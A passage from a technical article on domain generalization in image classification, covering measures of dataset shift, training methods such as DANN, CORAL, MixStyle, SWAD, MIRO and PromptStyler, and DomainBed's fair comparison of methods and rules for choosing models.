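The sketches share no backgrounds with the training data, so their diversity shift is ½(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1. The new photos have the same backgrounds as the training data, but the backgrounds no longer predict the class. The share of horses falls from 0.9 to 0.5 on grass and rises from 0.1 to 0.5 on streets, and the share of houses changes by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Each background contributes 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, and the correlation shift is half the sum of the two, or 0.4. In the mixture, the blank backgrounds give a diversity shift of ½ × 0.6 = 0.3, and the grass and street backgrounds give a correlation shift of √(0.5 × 0.2) × 0.8 ≈ 0.25.

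Neither definition covers a change only in how often a shared feature occurs. In the mixture, grass falls from 50% to 20% of the images, but this doesn't count as diversity shift because grass still occurs in both datasets. If 90% of the remaining grass images still showed horses, it wouldn't count as correlation shift either. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), which still uses the division, describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, in which P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. The formula for diversity shift is narrower than that description suggests, because it leaves out these changes in frequency.

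### Where the datasets fall

Images don't come with a list of features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training images from test images, given each image's class. The network learns features that differ between the two sets. They then estimate how densely the training images and the test images each fill the space of these features. Regions where either density is almost zero count towards diversity shift, and regions where both are well above zero count towards correlation shift.

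| Dataset | What differs between training and test data | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | Style | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Office-Home | Style and setting | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife camera | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between a digit's colour and its label | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |

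Camelyon17 contains tissue images from five hospitals, which differ in their patients and in how they stain slides and capture images. The result groups it with PACS and Office-Home, because in all three the test data have features that are missing from the training data. This similarity is broad, since a new shade of stain and the absence of all texture both count as new features, but a classifier might cope with one and not the other.

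The estimate for Camelyon17 is also too imprecise to determine whether changing hospitals is a bigger shift than changing styles. Its value of 1.07 is above the theoretical maximum of 1, and its error is 0.80.

These values also don't indicate how hard a dataset is, as Ye and colleagues warn. With ordinary training, their ResNet-18 scored 94.7% on Camelyon17, 81.5% on PACS and 63.3% on Office-Home, even though Office-Home had the smallest estimated shift of the three. The number of classes probably explains much of this, since Camelyon17 has two and Office-Home has 65. Office-Home's diversity shift may be low because its two photographic domains share many features.

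A change of style can appear more as correlation shift than as diversity shift. Ye and colleagues compared ordinary ImageNet photos with ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, cartoons, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes. They estimated a diversity shift of 0.06 and a correlation shift of 0.21, which puts ImageNet-R nearer to Colored MNIST than to PACS, possibly because ImageNet has far more images than PACS and already includes some with features like those in ImageNet-R.

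### Measuring style by colour

Luo, Feinglass and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Stylistic Domain Generalization with Quantitative Domain Shift Measures*, used a simpler method that needs no trained network. They count how often each of the 256 levels of red, green and blue occurs in a set of images, which gives a distribution over 768 values. To compare two distributions they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones:

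$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Inter-Domain Dissimilarity (IDD) is this divergence between two domains. Intra-Class Variation (ICV) measures how much the images of one class differ within a domain. Luo and colleagues compute it by splitting each class in half, taking the divergence between the halves and averaging over the classes.

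The photos and paintings in PACS are very close to ImageNet as measured by IDD, as are all four VLCS domains, while the PACS sketches and the game drawings in DomainNet are far from it. The sketches and game drawings also have much lower ICV than the other domains in their datasets, which makes sense because most of their pixels are white regardless of class.

Colour captures only part of what changes with style. Shuffling all the pixels within each image would destroy every shape and texture but leave both measures the same. PACS paintings, for example, are almost as close to ImageNet in colour as PACS photos are, yet AlexNet was about 24 points less accurate on them. It did no better on paintings than on cartoons, although cartoons are the domain whose colours are closest to those of sketches.

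### How the choice of features affects the result

Measures based on a network's features can take shape and texture into account, but the result depends on the network. Ye and colleagues repeated their PACS estimates with several networks. Their 20 estimates of diversity shift with ResNet-18 ranged from 0.56 to 0.97. With EfficientNet-b3, a network of about the same size, the estimates ranged from 0.58 to 2.68, although the true value cannot exceed 1. Correlation shift stayed close to zero with every network. The finding that PACS has mainly diversity shift is therefore much more reliable than the figure of 0.81.

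Training a network also changes the distances between domains. Luo and colleagues found that PACS sketches were far from photos and paintings but fairly close to cartoons when compared by raw colours. When compared by the features of a network given ordinary training on the other three domains, sketches were closer to photos and paintings but further from cartoons than before.

*What's in a Latent?* (2025) compares six pretrained networks, including CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet-50, by how closely natural groups in their features match the domain labels. The network that separated the domains best varied with the dataset and its type of shift. Wrong domain labels, such as photos filed under paintings, also affect the score, so it is more useful for comparing networks than as an absolute measure of how distinct the domains are. Li and colleagues' comparison of PACS and VLCS also depends on the network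 used, because it relies on features from an AlexNet-like network. The gap between the two datasets could be larger or smaller for a model that relies more on shape.

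## Which training methods did these datasets encourage?

Ordinary training uses each image's class label but ignores its domain. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet provide both, so they suit methods that compare domains during training or imitate new ones. These methods must all assume something about what can change in an image without changing its label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider the choice of this assumption central to research on domain generalization.

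Some of the main methods make features alike across domains, and some change the style of images during training. Others average a network's weights or keep its features close to their pretrained values. The most recent ones describe styles in words.

### Making features alike across domains

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) introduced DANN, a training method for domain adaptation. It is based on the idea that if a network's features don't indicate whether an image is a photo or a cartoon, a classifier that works on the features of photos should also work on those of cartoons. In DANN, a feature extractor computes features from the image, a label predictor uses them to predict the class, and a domain classifier uses them to predict the domain. Training improves the domain classifier while changing the feature extractor to make the domain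 classifier fail.

Let θ_f, θ_y and θ_d be the weights of the feature extractor, label predictor and domain classifier. With *L*_y as the average loss for the labels and *L*_d as the average loss for the domains, the objective is

$$E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_d) = L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y) - \lambda\, L_d(\theta_f,\theta_d)$$

Training looks for weights θ_f and θ_y that minimize *E* and weights θ_d that maximize it. The number λ sets the importance of hiding the domain. Each step, with a learning rate μ, makes three updates:

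$$\theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_y}, \qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_d}, \qquad \theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_f} - \lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_f}\right)$$

The minus sign before λ in the last update moves the features in the direction that increases the domain classifier's loss. Ganin and colleagues implement this with a "gradient reversal layer" between the features and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features on unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 during backpropagation, so standard software can train the network.

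The justification comes from a theorem by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and others. Leaving out terms that depend on the amount of data, it limits the error on the target domain, *R*_T, as follows:

$$R_T \le R_S + d(S,T) + \beta$$

Here *R*_S is the error on the source domain, *d* measures how easily a classifier can tell the two domains apart, and β is the lowest total error that a single classifier can achieve on both. If the domain classifier has an error rate ε, a simple estimate of *d* is 2(1 − 2ε). The estimate is 2 when the domain classifier is always correct and 0 when it does no better than chance.

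In domain generalization, the domain classifier has no target images to learn from. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, explain that researchers instead train it to tell the source domains apart. In a PACS test on sketches, for instance, it has to distinguish photos, paintings and cartoons. Sicilia et al. point out that the original theorem doesn't justify this change, because it includes the distance between source and target but not the distances between sources.

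A newer theorem, which Sicilia and colleagues extend, includes both the largest distance between any two sources and the distance from the target to the most similar mixture of the sources. Nobody can measure the second distance without target images. Aligning photos, paintings and cartoons may therefore do little for sketches if no mixture of the three resembles sketches.

Another problem is that when class proportions differ between domains, features can't hide the domain perfectly without losing some information about the class. If horses made up a tenth of the photos and a third of the cartoons, for example, recognising a horse would make it more likely that the image was a cartoon.

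CORAL, short for correlation alignment, pursues the same goal without a domain classifier. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compare the covariance matrices of the features, which record how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. With *d* features and covariance matrices *C*_S and *C*_T for the source and target, their loss is

$$L_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T\rVert_F^2$$

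The double bars with the subscript *F* mean that the differences between matching entries are squared and added up. For example, suppose two features each have a variance of 1 in both domains, and their covariance is 0.8 in the source and 0 in the target. The matrices then differ by 0.8 in two entries, so the loss is (0.64 + 0.64) / 16 = 0.08.

Sun and Saenko add the CORAL loss to the classification loss, because a network trained on the CORAL loss alone could bring it to zero by giving every image the same features. When they adapted a network from the Amazon images in Office-31 to the webcam images, the distance between the covariances ended up at least 100 times larger without the CORAL loss than with it.

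The version in DomainBed aligns the source domains with each other and also matches their means. If *m*ᵢ and *C*ᵢ are the mean and covariance of the features in domain *i*, its penalty has the form below, apart from scaling constants:

$$\sum_{i<j}\Big(\lVert m_i-m_j\rVert^2+\lVert C_i-C_j\rVert_F^2\Big)$$

Two distributions can match on these statistics and still differ. A feature's values might form two tight clusters in one domain and spread evenly in another, with the same mean and variance in both. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that CORAL may miss such structure.

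Both methods assume that a classifier can recognise the class without the features that distinguish the domains. This is plausible for PACS, since knowing that an image is a cartoon reveals little about whether it shows a dog. Both methods are older than PACS, and Sun and Saenko tested theirs on the photos in Office-31, so the idea didn't come from the style datasets.

### Changing the style of training images

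Another method is to vary the style of the training images while keeping their labels. Geirhos and colleagues had used it on ImageNet to make a network rely more on shape. *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (Somavarapu, Ma and Kira, 2020) applied it to domain generalization.

Their style transfer changes the channels of a convolutional network. A channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one pattern, such as a colour or a type of edge, appears at each position in an image. The mean and standard deviation of a channel over all positions contain little information about where things are, but a lot about colour and texture. A technique called adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN) replaces these two statistics with those of another image. If *x* is a value in a channel with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the style image has μ′ and σ′ for the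 same channel, the new value is

$$x_{\text{new}} = \sigma'\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu'$$

For example, suppose a channel has the values 1, 3, 3 and 1 at four positions, so its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. The style image has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A value of 3 is one standard deviation above the old mean, so it moves to one standard deviation above the new mean, which is 5 + 2 = 7. A value of 1 is one standard deviation below, so it becomes 5 − 2 = 3. The channel is now 3, 7, 7, 3. The high values stay in the same places, which preserves much of the object's shape, but the overall level and contrast match the style image. Another network, the decoder, then turns the altered channels back into a picture.

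Somavarapu and colleagues restyled each training image with 10% probability and kept its label. The styles came from either a collection of paintings or the other source domains. The two versions averaged 84.6% and 84.5% on PACS, so the source domains provided enough variety without extra data.

In *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*, Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi (2021) similarly restyled PACS images, with 90% probability. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 81.6% on sketches but fell slightly on photos, from 95.8% to 95.0%. In Office-Home, it rose by 5.4 points on Clipart and 1.6 on Art, but fell by less than a point on each of the two photographic domains. Restyling helped mainly where the target differed in style. It also brought little benefit on the photos in VLCS, where Somavarapu and colleagues' best version beat the best earlier method they compared under the same procedure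 by only 0.2 points, compared with more than two points on PACS.

### MixStyle

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, change styles inside the classifier itself, so they don't need to generate any images. Their method pairs each image in a training batch with another, chosen either at random or from a different domain. It then mixes the statistics of the two images, using a random weight *w* between 0 and 1:

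$$\mu_{\text{mix}} = w\mu+(1-w)\mu', \qquad \sigma_{\text{mix}} = w\sigma+(1-w)\sigma', \qquad x_{\text{new}} = \sigma_{\text{mix}}\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu_{\text{mix}}$$

In the example above, a weight of 0.9 gives a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 1.1, so a value of 3 becomes 3.4. Zhou and colleagues draw *w* from a distribution in which values near 0 and 1 are most likely, so one of the two styles usually dominates. They mix styles with a probability of 50% during training and never during testing. The method adds no learned parameters to the network and takes a few lines of code.

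PACS directly influenced MixStyle. Zhou and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel for PACS images after the first of the four blocks of layers in a ResNet-18. The four domains formed clearly separate groups. They concluded that domain is closely related to style, and that mixing the statistics of two domains imitates a new one. Mixing statistics between images from different domains gave an accuracy of 83.7% on PACS, compared with 80.4% for images from the same domain.

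The benefit depends on where in the network the mixing takes place:

| Blocks after which MixStyle is applied | Accuracy on PACS (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5 |
| 1 | 80.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 81.6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 82.8 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 75.6 |
| 1 and 4 | 76.3 |

Applying MixStyle after the fourth block as well makes the network less accurate than it was without MixStyle. After this block, the network averages each channel over all positions and chooses a class from these averages alone, so the channel means contain the evidence for the label as well as style. Mixing them can give an image of a horse some of the features of a house while its label remains "horse".

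MixStyle's success on PACS didn't carry over to Office-Home and DomainNet in a later comparison. *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lists its accuracy as well below that of ordinary training on both datasets. A follow-up by MixStyle's inventors, *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021), extends the method to unlabelled images and describes domains as "often", rather than always, characterised by style.

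### When style is evidence for the label

Restyling assumes that colour and texture can change without affecting the correct answer. Suppose a classifier has to separate ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, and the channel in the example responds to red. The image with a mean of 2 shows an unripe tomato, and the image with a mean of 5 shows a ripe one. Restyling makes the unripe tomato as red as the ripe one but keeps the label "unripe", which teaches the classifier to ignore the redness it needs to tell them apart.

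The damage depends on how often this happens. If the two classes are equally common and the style image is chosen at random, half of the restyled images take their colour from the wrong class. At the 90% restyling rate that Cappio Borlino and colleagues used for PACS, that would be 45% of the training images, and colour would be almost useless for telling the classes apart. MixStyle does less damage. If it is applied after a single block, it is active half the time, the partner image comes from the other class in half of those cases, and the partner's statistics outweigh the image's own in half of those. The redness would then be closer to the wrong class in about one image in eight.

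Restyling training images assumes that changing an image's colour and texture doesn't change its class. This seems safe for PACS, because its sketches have no colour and almost no texture but people can still name what they show, so colour can't be essential to any of the seven classes. The assumption is less certain for DomainNet, which has classes for both horses and zebras, because a horse given a zebra's texture might acquire stripes. Restyling is riskier for medical, satellite and aerial images, where Burgert and colleagues found that models rely more on colour or texture.

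This problem can arise even if the link between image and label is the same in every domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz believe the link is probably the same across domains in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST. But MixStyle also needs the style it changes to be uninformative about the label. For example, if two greenhouses use different cameras but red tomatoes are ripe in both, the greenhouse doesn't affect which tomatoes count as ripe, but colour still helps to predict ripeness.

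DomainBed's version of ordinary training already makes a mild form of the same assumption. It randomly alters the colours of training images and converts 10% of them to greyscale, except in the two handwritten-digit datasets.

Restyling can help even when colour is useful. Zhou and colleagues also tested MixStyle on matching pictures of the same person from different cameras, where the colour of clothes is presumably a helpful clue. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, MixStyle raised the average precision of the matches from 19.3% to 23.8%. One possible reason is that cameras reproduce colours differently, so exact shades are unreliable. Contrasts within an image, such as a light shirt above dark trousers, also survive the mixing.

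### Averaging weights

Some methods make no direct use of style or domain labels. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages a network's weights from many points during training to find a "flat" solution, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. A change of domain changes the loss for given weights, so a solution in the middle of a wide, low region should be safer than one at its edge or in a narrow dip.

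To express this mathematically, they replace the ordinary training loss *E* with the worst loss within a distance γ of the weights θ:

$$E^{\gamma}(\theta) = \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\gamma} E(\theta+\Delta)$$

They prove that, with high probability, the error on the target domain is below the sum of this worst-case loss, a term for the distance between the source and target domains, and a term that depends on the amount of data. A flatter solution can reduce the worst-case loss but not the distance between domains. The proof assumes that a single rule assigns the correct labels in all domains.

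SWAD doesn't minimize the worst-case loss directly. It works as follows:

1. Train in the ordinary way and keep track of the loss on validation images from the source domains.
2. Start collecting weights at the first iteration, *t*_s, after which this loss fails to improve for a set number of iterations.
3. Stop at iteration *t*_e, when the loss has stayed above a tolerance, such as a certain multiple of its value at *t*_s, for a set number of iterations.
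4. Use the average of all the weights in between:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{t_e-t_s+1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t$$

SWAD collects weights at every iteration, while stochastic weight averaging, an earlier method, collects them only once every few passes through the data and usually averages fewer than ten sets. In measurements on PACS, SWAD found flatter solutions than either ordinary training or the earlier method.

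The small size of the style datasets influenced SWAD more than their range of styles did. Cha and colleagues observed that ordinary training quickly overfits on datasets as small as PACS and VLCS, and the validation loss rises again after a few passes through the data. SWAD therefore stops collecting weights when that loss rises. It doesn't rely on assumptions about which visual properties can vary, so it avoids MixStyle's problem with tomatoes.

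### Preserving pretrained features

MIRO, introduced by Cha and colleagues in 2022, keeps a network's features close to those of the pretrained backbone. Their paper begins with the limits of methods that align the source domains, such as CORAL. On DomainNet, CORAL's accuracy was between 47% and 60% on four of the domains but only 19.7% on infographics and 13.4% on game drawings. Part of this gap exists because infographics are hard to classify. Cha and colleagues argue that when a domain differs this much from the sources, classifying its images requires information that the sources can't supply.

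They imagine an "oracle", an ideal model whose features work in every possible domain, and aim to maximize the mutual information between its features and those of the network. Mutual information measures how much one set of features reveals about another. No oracle exists, so they use the pretrained backbone in its place. During training, each image passes through both the network and an unchanged copy of the backbone. If *z*ₖ is the network's value for feature *k* and *z*ₖ⁰ is the copy's, the loss for an image is

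$$L = L_y + \lambda\sum_k\left[\log\sigma_k^2+\frac{(z_k^0-z_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}\right]$$

The network learns the variances σₖ² along with its weights. A large variance reduces the penalty for changing a feature, but the logarithm term penalizes large variances. The best variance for a feature equals the average squared difference between the network and the copy. Features that need to change a lot can therefore do so, while the rest stay near their pretrained values. The learned variances were small in the early layers and larger near the output, which suggests that the network kept its general features and adapted those specific to the task.

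Cha and colleagues tested the idea on PACS by training a model on all four domains as a substitute for the oracle. Of the networks they compared, those trained with MIRO shared the most information with this substitute. Ordinary fine-tuning of a large backbone pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images reduced the information it shared with the substitute. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can damage good features.

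MIRO assumes that the pretrained features already suit the target domain, but results on the style datasets cast doubt on this for a backbone pretrained on ImageNet. With that backbone, increasing λ lowered accuracy, most clearly on cartoons and sketches. With backbones pretrained on the Instagram images or on CLIP's 400 million captioned images, a larger λ raised accuracy substantially. Cha and colleagues suspect the difference arises because ImageNet contains hardly any paintings or sketches.

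### Describing styles in words

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers, called features, of the same length. Training moves each image's features toward those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The text "a photo of a dog" therefore ends up near photos of dogs, and CLIP can classify an image by finding the nearest class name. A classifier trained on text features can also work on image features.

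Cho, Nam and colleagues (2023), in *PromptStyler*, use this to train a classifier for PACS without any images. They start from the prompt "a S style of a dog", where S is an invented word. CLIP represents each word as a vector, and the method learns 80 vectors for S, one after another, to stand for 80 styles. Let *T* be the text encoder and cos the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The first of two losses makes style *i* different from all the earlier styles:

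$$L_{\text{style}} = \frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\big|\cos\big(T(\text{a }S_i\text{ style of a}),\,T(\text{a }S_j\text{ style of a})\big)\big|$$

The second loss prevents the style from changing the class. Let *z*ₘₙ be the cosine similarity between "a Sᵢ style of a [class *m*]" and the plain name of class *n*. With *N* classes, the loss is

$$L_{\text{content}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(z_{mm})}{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(z_{mn})}$$

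This loss is low when "a Sᵢ style of a dog" is closer to "dog" than to "horse" or "guitar". After learning the styles, Cho and colleagues combine each with every class name. For PACS, 80 styles and 7 classes give 560 text features. They train a linear classifier on these features and then apply it to the output of CLIP's image encoder. All the training takes about 30 minutes on one graphics card.

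PromptStyler is the method here most explicitly based on the idea behind PACS, that domains are styles and an object's class stays the same in any style. Its second loss penalizes styles that change the class, a safeguard MixStyle lacks, but it relies on CLIP's text encoder to detect the change. The method also needs CLIP to represent the target images well, and it did poorly on wildlife photos, where CLIP is weak.

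Learning the style vectors added little to PromptStyler's accuracy on PACS. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, the method scored 93.2%, compared with 90.7% for CLIP using the prompt "a photo of a" plus the class name. When Cho and colleagues left the 80 vectors at their random starting values, using neither loss, the method still scored 92.6%. Learning the vectors helped much more on VLCS, where accuracy rose from 78.3% to 82.3%, even though all of that dataset's domains are photos. The vectors may therefore represent many kinds of variation besides artistic style.

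Later methods kept the basic approach but changed how they generate the styles. *DPStyler* (2024) combines the two stages of training into one, so it doesn't have to learn each style vector separately. It also adds a "style remover", a component meant to keep only the features that stay the same across styles.

*BatStyler* (2025) addresses a problem with PromptStyler, whose styles become less diverse and whose training slows down as the numbers of styles and classes grow. PromptStyler's second loss compares every class with every class, including itself, which takes 49 comparisons for the seven classes of PACS but 119,025 for the 345 classes of DomainNet. Each new style must also avoid confusing any of these classes, so the styles can differ less from one another when there are more classes. *BatStyler* loosens this restriction by using coarser categories, and provides a template of styles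 spread evenly through CLIP's feature space.

Other researchers learn the wording of prompts from labelled images. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) describe several such methods in *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation*. CoOp replaces handwritten words such as "a photo of a" with vectors learned from training images, while CLIP's own weights stay fixed. CoCoOp adjusts these vectors for each image, and KgCoOp keeps them close to the handwritten prompt so that they still work for new classes. Like MIRO, KgCoOp limits how far training on a small dataset can move a model away from what it learned in pretraining.

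## Did the specialised methods beat ordinary training?

The first results on PACS suggested that ordinary training would be hard to beat. With AlexNet, ordinary training averaged 67.05% accuracy, only 2.16 points below Li and colleagues' own specialised method. It also beat two of the four earlier specialised methods they tested.

| Method | Features | Photos as target (%) | Mean of the other three targets (%) | Mean of all four (%) |
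|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRE-SVM | Fixed | 85.53 | 50.15 | 58.99 |
| D-MTAE | Fixed | 91.12 | 55.59 | 64.48 |
| Ordinary training | Fine-tuned | 87.70 | 60.17 | 67.05 |
| DSN | Fine-tuned | 83.25 | 62.08 | 67.37 |
| uDICA | Fixed | 91.78 | 60.08 | 68.00 |
| Li and colleagues' method | Fine-tuned | 89.50 | 62.45 | 69.21 |

uDICA, which Muandet and colleagues introduced in 2013, beat ordinary training when the target was photos and matched it on the other three targets. It used features learned from ImageNet photos without changing them, which helps on photos. Li and colleagues considered the photo test the least useful of the four, because photos are already plentiful.

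The accuracy of ordinary training also depends on how well it is done. In 2021, Cappio Borlino and colleagues used it to train AlexNet on PACS and got 71.80%, higher than the specialised method had scored in 2017. This was 4.75 points above the 2017 result for ordinary training with the same network, so the gain probably came from details such as the learning rate, the length of training and the random cropping of images. A new method can therefore appear to be an improvement just because its inventors trained it more carefully than the baseline.

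### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz designed DomainBed to remove such differences. The first release, in July 2020, compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven datasets: PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet, VLCS, Terra Incognita (wildlife photos), and two sets of handwritten digits (Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST). All the methods used the same ResNet-50 backbone, except on the digits, where they shared a smaller network.

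For each method and each target domain, the procedure was as follows:

1. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as a learning rate between 0.00001 and about 0.0003 and a batch size between 8 and 45.
2. Train a network with each combination on 80% of the images in each source domain.
3. Choose one of the 20 networks by a fixed selection rule.
4. Measure its accuracy on 80% of the images in the target domain.
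5. Repeat everything three times, with new settings, new random starting values and new splits of the data, and report the mean and its standard error.

DomainBed's error bars include the effect of luck in the search for settings. This is unusual, because many researchers repeat only the final training run, with settings they have already chosen.

The experiment involved training 45,900 networks. The seven datasets have 31 domains, so nine methods with 20 combinations and three repetitions would need only 16,740. Most of the rest were presumably trained for one of the selection rules, which requires extra networks with two domains left out of training.

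The published 2021 version covers 14 methods and 58,000 trained networks. The table shows both versions' results on the style datasets when settings were chosen using only source images.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, 2020 (%) | Best rival, 2020 (%) | Ordinary training, 2021 (%) | Best rival, 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 86.0 ± 0.2 (CORAL) | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 86.3 ± 0.2 (SagNet) |
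| Office-Home | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 69.0 ± 0.1 (Mixup) | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 (CORAL) |
| DomainNet | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 41.8 ± 0.2 (CORAL) | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 41.5 ± 0.1 (CORAL) |
| Mean of all seven datasets | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 66.6 | 67.5 (CORAL) |

SagNet trains a network to ignore style, and Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. MLDG, which simulates domain shifts during training, tied with CORAL on DomainNet in 2020.

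No method in either version beat ordinary training by more than one point on average over the seven datasets, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that none of the improvements was statistically significant. Of the 13 specialised methods in the published version, only two did better than ordinary training on PACS, four on Office-Home and two on DomainNet. CORAL was the only one to do better on all three. Three methods scored between 33% and 34% on DomainNet, compared with 40.9% for ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advised practitioners to use either ordinary training or CORAL.

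CORAL beat ordinary training by 2.2 points on Office-Home in the published version, a larger gain than its average over the seven datasets. The gap is about five times its standard error. With three repetitions, that gives a p-value of about 0.007 for a single planned comparison, or about 0.09 after allowing for the choice of the best among 13 rivals. But CORAL also led on Office-Home under every selection rule in both the first release and the published version, so the gain is probably real. It was largest on Art, at 4.0 points, and smallest on Product, at 0.7.

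### Results that shrank under equal conditions

In the first release of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz claimed that ordinary training outperformed all previously published results. The published version lists three earlier PACS results above the 85.5% they got with ordinary training, so it makes the claim only for the average across datasets. The highest was 87.8%, for RSC, a method that repeatedly suppresses the features a network relies on most. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC themselves, it scored 85.2%.

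Accuracy depended more on the backbone than on the method. With ordinary training, replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 79.1% to 85.5% on PACS, from 60.0% to 66.5% on Office-Home and from 35.3% to 40.9% on DomainNet. A paper that compared a new method on ResNet-50 with older results on ResNet-18 could therefore report a gain of about six points even if the method had no effect.

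With ResNet-50, random changes to the training images, such as crops and altered colours, added 2.3 points on PACS but subtracted 1.2 on Office-Home and 0.5 on DomainNet. A baseline that used the wrong image changes for a dataset could therefore lose more points than most specialised methods gained over ordinary training.

### Choosing a model without target data

Training a network involves many choices, including the learning rate, the strength of any penalty and when to stop. Researchers normally compare the options on validation data, which come from the same distribution as the test data but are not used in training. No such data are available in domain generalization. Validation images from the source domains can be misleading, because a network that relies on texture might do well on new photos and paintings but fail on sketches.

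Any selection rule therefore depends on an assumption about how the target relates to the sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. Theory offers limited help. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) found that the domain adaptation theory of Ben-David and others did not closely explain how well ordinarily trained networks performed on unseen domains.

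DomainBed includes three selection rules. If sketches are the target, they work as follows:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the settings with the highest accuracy on the 20% of photos, paintings and cartoons kept out of training. It assumes that the target is similar to the sources.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** trains three extra networks for each combination of settings, leaving out photos, paintings or cartoons in turn. It picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the omitted styles, then trains on all three. It assumes that the sources and the target are all typical examples of some wider range of domains.
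- **Oracle selection** picks the settings with the highest accuracy on 20% of the sketches. It uses labelled target data, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to compare methods.

Here, oracle selection allows only one check against the target images for each combination of settings, after the last training step. Without this limit, a researcher could train on the sketches. The final score comes from the other 80% of the sketches, so chance success on the images used to choose a network doesn't inflate its score.

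| Selection rule, with ordinary training | PACS (%) | Office-Home (%) | DomainNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 85.5 | 66.5 | 40.9 |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | 83.0 | 65.7 | 40.6 |
| Oracle selection | 86.7 | 66.4 | 41.3 |

Cross-validation resembles the final test more closely than training-domain validation does, but it gave worse results on all three datasets. One possible reason is that it scores each combination of settings using networks trained on one fewer domain, and the best settings for two source domains may not be the best for three. On PACS, it also averages over only three held-out styles.

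Oracle selection raised accuracy by 1.2 points on PACS but made little difference on Office-Home or DomainNet. It added 2.1 points on average across all seven datasets, mostly because of Colored MNIST and the wildlife photos. Within PACS, the largest gain was on sketches, from 79.3% to 82.7%, while accuracy on photos fell by a point. Accuracy can fall because oracle selection can pick only the final state of each network, whereas the other rules can pick an earlier one.

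A method can look better than it is when papers use different rules for choosing settings. VREx, a method that penalizes differences in error between the source domains, scored 84.9% on PACS with training-domain validation and 87.2% with oracle selection. Ordinary training scored 85.5% with training-domain validation, so comparing that with VREx's oracle score would suggest an improvement of 1.7 points. When both methods use the same rule, VREx is 0.6 points behind with training-domain validation and 0.5 ahead with oracle selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that some papers don't explain how the settings were chosen, so the researchers may have used test data.

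### Sampling error

Even if two researchers used identical networks, their results would differ if they tested them on different sketches. The size of this sampling error depends on the number of test images. DomainBed scores networks on 80% of each PACS domain. If *A*ᵢ is the accuracy on domain *i* as a fraction and *n*ᵢ is the number of images scored, the standard error of the four-domain average is

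$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{A_i(1-A_i)}{n_i}}$$

The table uses the accuracies of ordinary training from the first release. The last column is 1.96 times the standard error, which gives a 95% interval.

| Target | Images scored | Accuracy (%) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 1,638 | 88.1 | ± 1.6 |
| Cartoon | 1,875 | 78.0 | ± 1.9 |
| Photo | 1,336 | 97.8 | ± 0.8 |
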